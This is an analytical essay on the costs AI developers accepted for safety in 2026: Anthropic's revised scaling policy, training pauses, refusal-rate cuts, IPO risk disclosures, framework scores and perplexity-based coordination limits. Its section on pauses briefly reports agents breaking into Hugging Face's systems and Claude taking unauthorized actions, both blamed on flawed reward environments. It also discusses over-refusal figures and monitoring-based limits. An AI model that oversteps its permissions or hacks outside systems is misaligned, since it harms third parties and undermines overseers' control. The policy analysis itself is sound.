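Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before reaching the next level.

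Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. It had already met the requirements for its models at the time, mainly with classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic (2026) says it did so alone and "at reasonable costs". It expected the requirements at later levels to be much harder to meet, and perhaps impossible for one company. It gave the example of Security Level 5, protection against the best-equipped states, which RAND described as "currently not possible".

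Anthropic also blamed inconclusive tests and slow governments. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic therefore had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the decision, because Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty before and introduced the safeguards as a precaution. But an unnecessary classifier uses some computing power and wrongly refuses some requests, while an unnecessary pause could make a company lose its lead. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Shlegeris's "rushed reasonable developer" would reason the same way.

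The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic therefore gave up the one commitment whose cost had no upper limit and kept the documentation requirements, which have a small and predictable cost.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some called such commitments worthless. These critics were right that Anthropic did not keep its promise once doing so looked costly. However, Anthropic had not yet reached the levels in question, so the decision is evidence about a cost it expected. It did accept some actual delays later in the year.

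### Pauses without a promise

By early September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, later wrote that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief). Anthropic announced another delay in November.

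| When (2026) | Developer | What it stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, one of them during a British government test |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
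| November to January | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no incident |

Both companies partly blamed the summer incidents on the environments where their models practised tasks for rewards. Continuing to train in a faulty environment could have taught the models more bad habits, so the companies might have needed to pause and fix the environments even if they cared only about selling a reliable product. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety rules.

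Employees may also have influenced the decisions. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. This fits Shlegeris's description of how valuable employees can make a company accept costs. However, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the letter was not simply a case of employees putting pressure on their leaders.

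Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence that a developer will accept costs, because no incident forced it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

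The pause may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post sharing the news, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished the first stage of training some new models and would use its chips for the later stages during the pause. If so, few chips would sit idle. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its original schedule and how it used its computing during the six weeks.

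Other parts of the announcement are harder to explain as a normal training cycle. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic had also held back the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as calling such delays to release and internal use "costly".

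Amodei proposed that labs across the industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic itself has committed only to trying a 14-day wait.

Anthropic had reason to repair its reputation. Shortly before the announcement, critics had published the statement calling the company unsafe, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices. A delay could reassure employees and regulators as well as reduce danger.

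Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If the company was worth $1 trillion, that was a gain of $70 billion. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which may have made the company look more valuable. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors reward caution, though it does suggest that they don't punish every delay.

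### When customers complain

In September 2026, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models with fewer safety interruptions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that customers had complained about how often the models refused legitimate requests. Anthropic said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that on cybersecurity questions some users would see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session.

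Anthropic spent weeks working on the biology filter, aiming to reduce false alarms without missing dangerous requests, so it would be wrong to conclude that it gave up 85% of the protection. The work was a direct cost that Anthropic accepted to reduce the indirect cost of false alarms. To judge how much a change like this reduces safety, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests the safeguards caught before and after it.

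Anthropic also changed how it watches for misuse. It initially required business customers to let it store their data, which many companies have legal or commercial reasons to refuse. The new system is meant to monitor for misuse without storing the data. This suggests that Anthropic would not keep losing customers over data storage if it could monitor them another way. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without an alternative.

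OpenAI appeared more cautious that week. It said its new Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and at first it gave only trusted testers access to the strongest of these abilities. It warned other users that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task. OpenAI could lose sales to security firms and annoy customers, some of whom might switch to Anthropic.

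OpenAI may have had less to lose than usual by turning customers away, because it already could not serve them all. Demand for Astra left the company so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI also had to reassure officials after the break-in at Hugging Face, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios expected them to keep alternating between optimism and caution, because investors wanted growth and regulators wanted prudence.

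Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in nine of those 90. If it can't find a permitted way to do those nine, obeying the code reduces its completed tasks to 81. Because the code is a draft, it commits Microsoft to little. The company's response when customers complain about unfinished tasks will be better evidence of what it accepts.

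### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about anything that could seriously hurt the business. Anthropic's October 2026 filing has about 69,800 words of such warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

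The warnings are of limited use for measuring what safety costs, because a company can satisfy its lawyers by describing a possible loss without estimating it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He also says the filing presents AI that helps build better AI as the core business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

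A month later, Amodei wrote in an essay on safety that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Both accounts could be true, but each suits its audience. Investors might sue a company that had hidden expensive plans, or avoid one that seemed eager to sacrifice their money, while readers of an essay on safety are more likely to admire a sacrifice.

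The filing's financial figures suggest that the salaries of employees moved to safety work matter less to Anthropic than what those people would otherwise have built. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for the $1.9 million biology trial about 69,000 times, though it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If each of the 100 employees moving to safety work cost $1 million a year, the total of $100 million would be only about 0.15% of annual revenue, based on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

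Lost customers can cost far more. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz mentions the data-storage rule as one problem, along with unpopular models, strong competition from Astra and a possible seasonal dip. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the slowdown the rule caused, but if it had reduced revenue by just 1%, the loss would have been about $170 million in three months.

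### Scores for written promises

The decisions described so far come from two rich American labs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

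The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% on audits and zero on risk limits, and another scores zero on audits and 60% on risk limits. With equal weights, each averages 30%, but a company that copied the first one's audit commitments and the second one's risk limits would score 60%.

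| Area | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and more than half scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk. A large lab could hire both for at most a few million dollars a year, so salaries are probably not the reason companies lack them. The indirect cost is a better explanation, because an executive with enough power might delay a release.

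A framework is weak evidence of what a company spends. The researchers checked whether written commitments were present without judging their quality, and those commitments may not match what a company does. Many are also vague. Most of the companies write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and several measure their risks relative to those of competitors. A company could comply with such a framework whether it spent heavily or nothing.

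A published safety framework can also understate what a developer does. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for violating its own framework, which gives a careful company a reason to promise less than it does. Two companies with equivalent safety teams could publish very different frameworks because one has more cautious lawyers.

Frameworks can also change quickly. Anthropic's high score was for a version it has since replaced, and it lists four versions that took effect between February and May 2026. The researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. The company with the best score in 2025 dropped its promise to pause a few months later, so buyers and regulators could not rely on the score as a guide to its later commitments.

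Scoring developers on their documents also makes it hard to compare American and Chinese companies, because a company without a framework can't receive a score, whatever it does in practice. Moonshot gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, which someone reading only frameworks would miss. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas, but this leaves less room for detail on each company. The most useful figures for comparing what developers give up for safety would be the share of staff and computing each devotes to it and how long each has delayed releases.

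### Why an agreement makes a cost easier to accept

A lab that adds a strict filter on its own may lose annoyed customers to a rival. If every lab adds the same filter, customers can't avoid it by switching. Some may stop using AI for the task, but no competitor gains from their departure.

Delays work the same way. Suppose a lab is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone waits six weeks, its lead falls to seven weeks. If both labs wait six weeks, it keeps its 13-week lead and loses only the money it would have earned in the meantime. An agreement can therefore make a developer willing to accept higher costs without changing its opinion about the danger.

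In a comment on the November delay, Roger Dearnaley, another LessWrong reader, used rough probabilities to explain why a worried company might refuse to stop alone. If it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it leads and 60% when someone else does, stopping alone lowers the chance by 20 percentage points. If a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance to 90%, the company should campaign for one and keep racing until it happens. A cynical company that only wanted to look responsible could do the same, so outsiders have to look at what each lab does to make an agreement possible.

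The two leading labs have moved towards a pause in development. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, while OpenAI said democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By September, OpenAI's Sam Altman was talking to staff at a meeting about a voluntary pause alongside rival labs.

Amodei thinks a developer's example can partly replace an agreement. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In this "race to the top", a safety measure also helps attract staff, which offsets part of its cost. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. However, a framework is easier to copy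 than a six-week delay, since a rival can gain more by using those six weeks to catch up than by delaying too.

An agreement also has to include the right companies. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year-long American pause could let Chinese labs take the lead. A centre at Fudan University, analysing Anthropic's proposal, notes that a pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to act under the same conditions, with effective verification, so both American and Chinese participation is essential.

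Amodei considers two forms of agreement, one that limits the computing power used for AI research and one that blocks the training or release of more capable models until their safeguards improve. He prefers the second because it rewards progress on safety, which a fixed limit on computing power would not do. If adequate safeguards would take six months to build, a lab that builds them in four can resume training or release two months earlier.

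### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

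That makes it hard to predict what joining would require of a lab. Anthropic had a similar problem with its policy. In 2023 it deliberately left the later levels undefined, then found them too demanding as it got closer to them. A lab might agree to a vague limit today and leave once it learns what the limit requires.

An agreement also needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist argues for perplexity in Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model predicts text one token at a time, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is on average. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss, so

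perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Under a shared limit, no lab would go below a set loss until its ability to monitor AI reached an agreed milestone.

Publishing these figures had a drawback, because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Pachocki says the need for shared safety measures outweighs that concern. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, knowing where competitors stand makes the race more dangerous, so sharing this information helps only if an agreement follows.

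In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so losses are not comparable between labs. If one lab's code were more repetitive and easier to predict, its model would have a lower loss without being more capable.

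The loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after the first stage of training. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. The difference comes from later training, mainly reinforcement learning. If labs agreed to limit only the loss, they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Both companies had partly blamed reinforcement learning for the summer's incidents.

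Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If the best models gain ten points a year and a dangerous ability is 20 points away, they would reach it in two years without a limit. At 52% of that speed, they would take 3.8 years, with a range of 2.7 to 5.7. Labs under a real limit would probably work harder on later training, which would shorten the delay. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

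Outside evaluators could solve the problem of private scales by testing every lab's model on the same secret collection of code. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's response includes evaluators who work inside the labs. Anthropic already gives METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. Evaluators could also test finished models, which would reveal gains from reinforcement learning, but they would then be measuring much more than perplexity.

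### The antitrust obstacle

A joint slowdown could break antitrust law, because it might leave customers with higher prices or worse products. The labs could bear it because customers couldn't switch to a faster rival, but the law is meant to prevent that loss of choice. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in September when it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

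OpenAI's proposal may partly avoid the legal problem, because each lab could adopt the common limits individually. But without an agreement, a lab has no assurance that its rivals will stop at the same point, and the more firmly an agreement binds the labs, the more they need legal permission for it.

A law that imposed the same limit on every lab would remove the need for a private agreement. Amodei suggests that Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted, and the employees also asked the government for help in their letter. Until such a law exists, each lab has to decide how much of its lead it is willing to risk alone. The longest delay Anthropic or OpenAI has announced so far is six weeks, with an option to extend.
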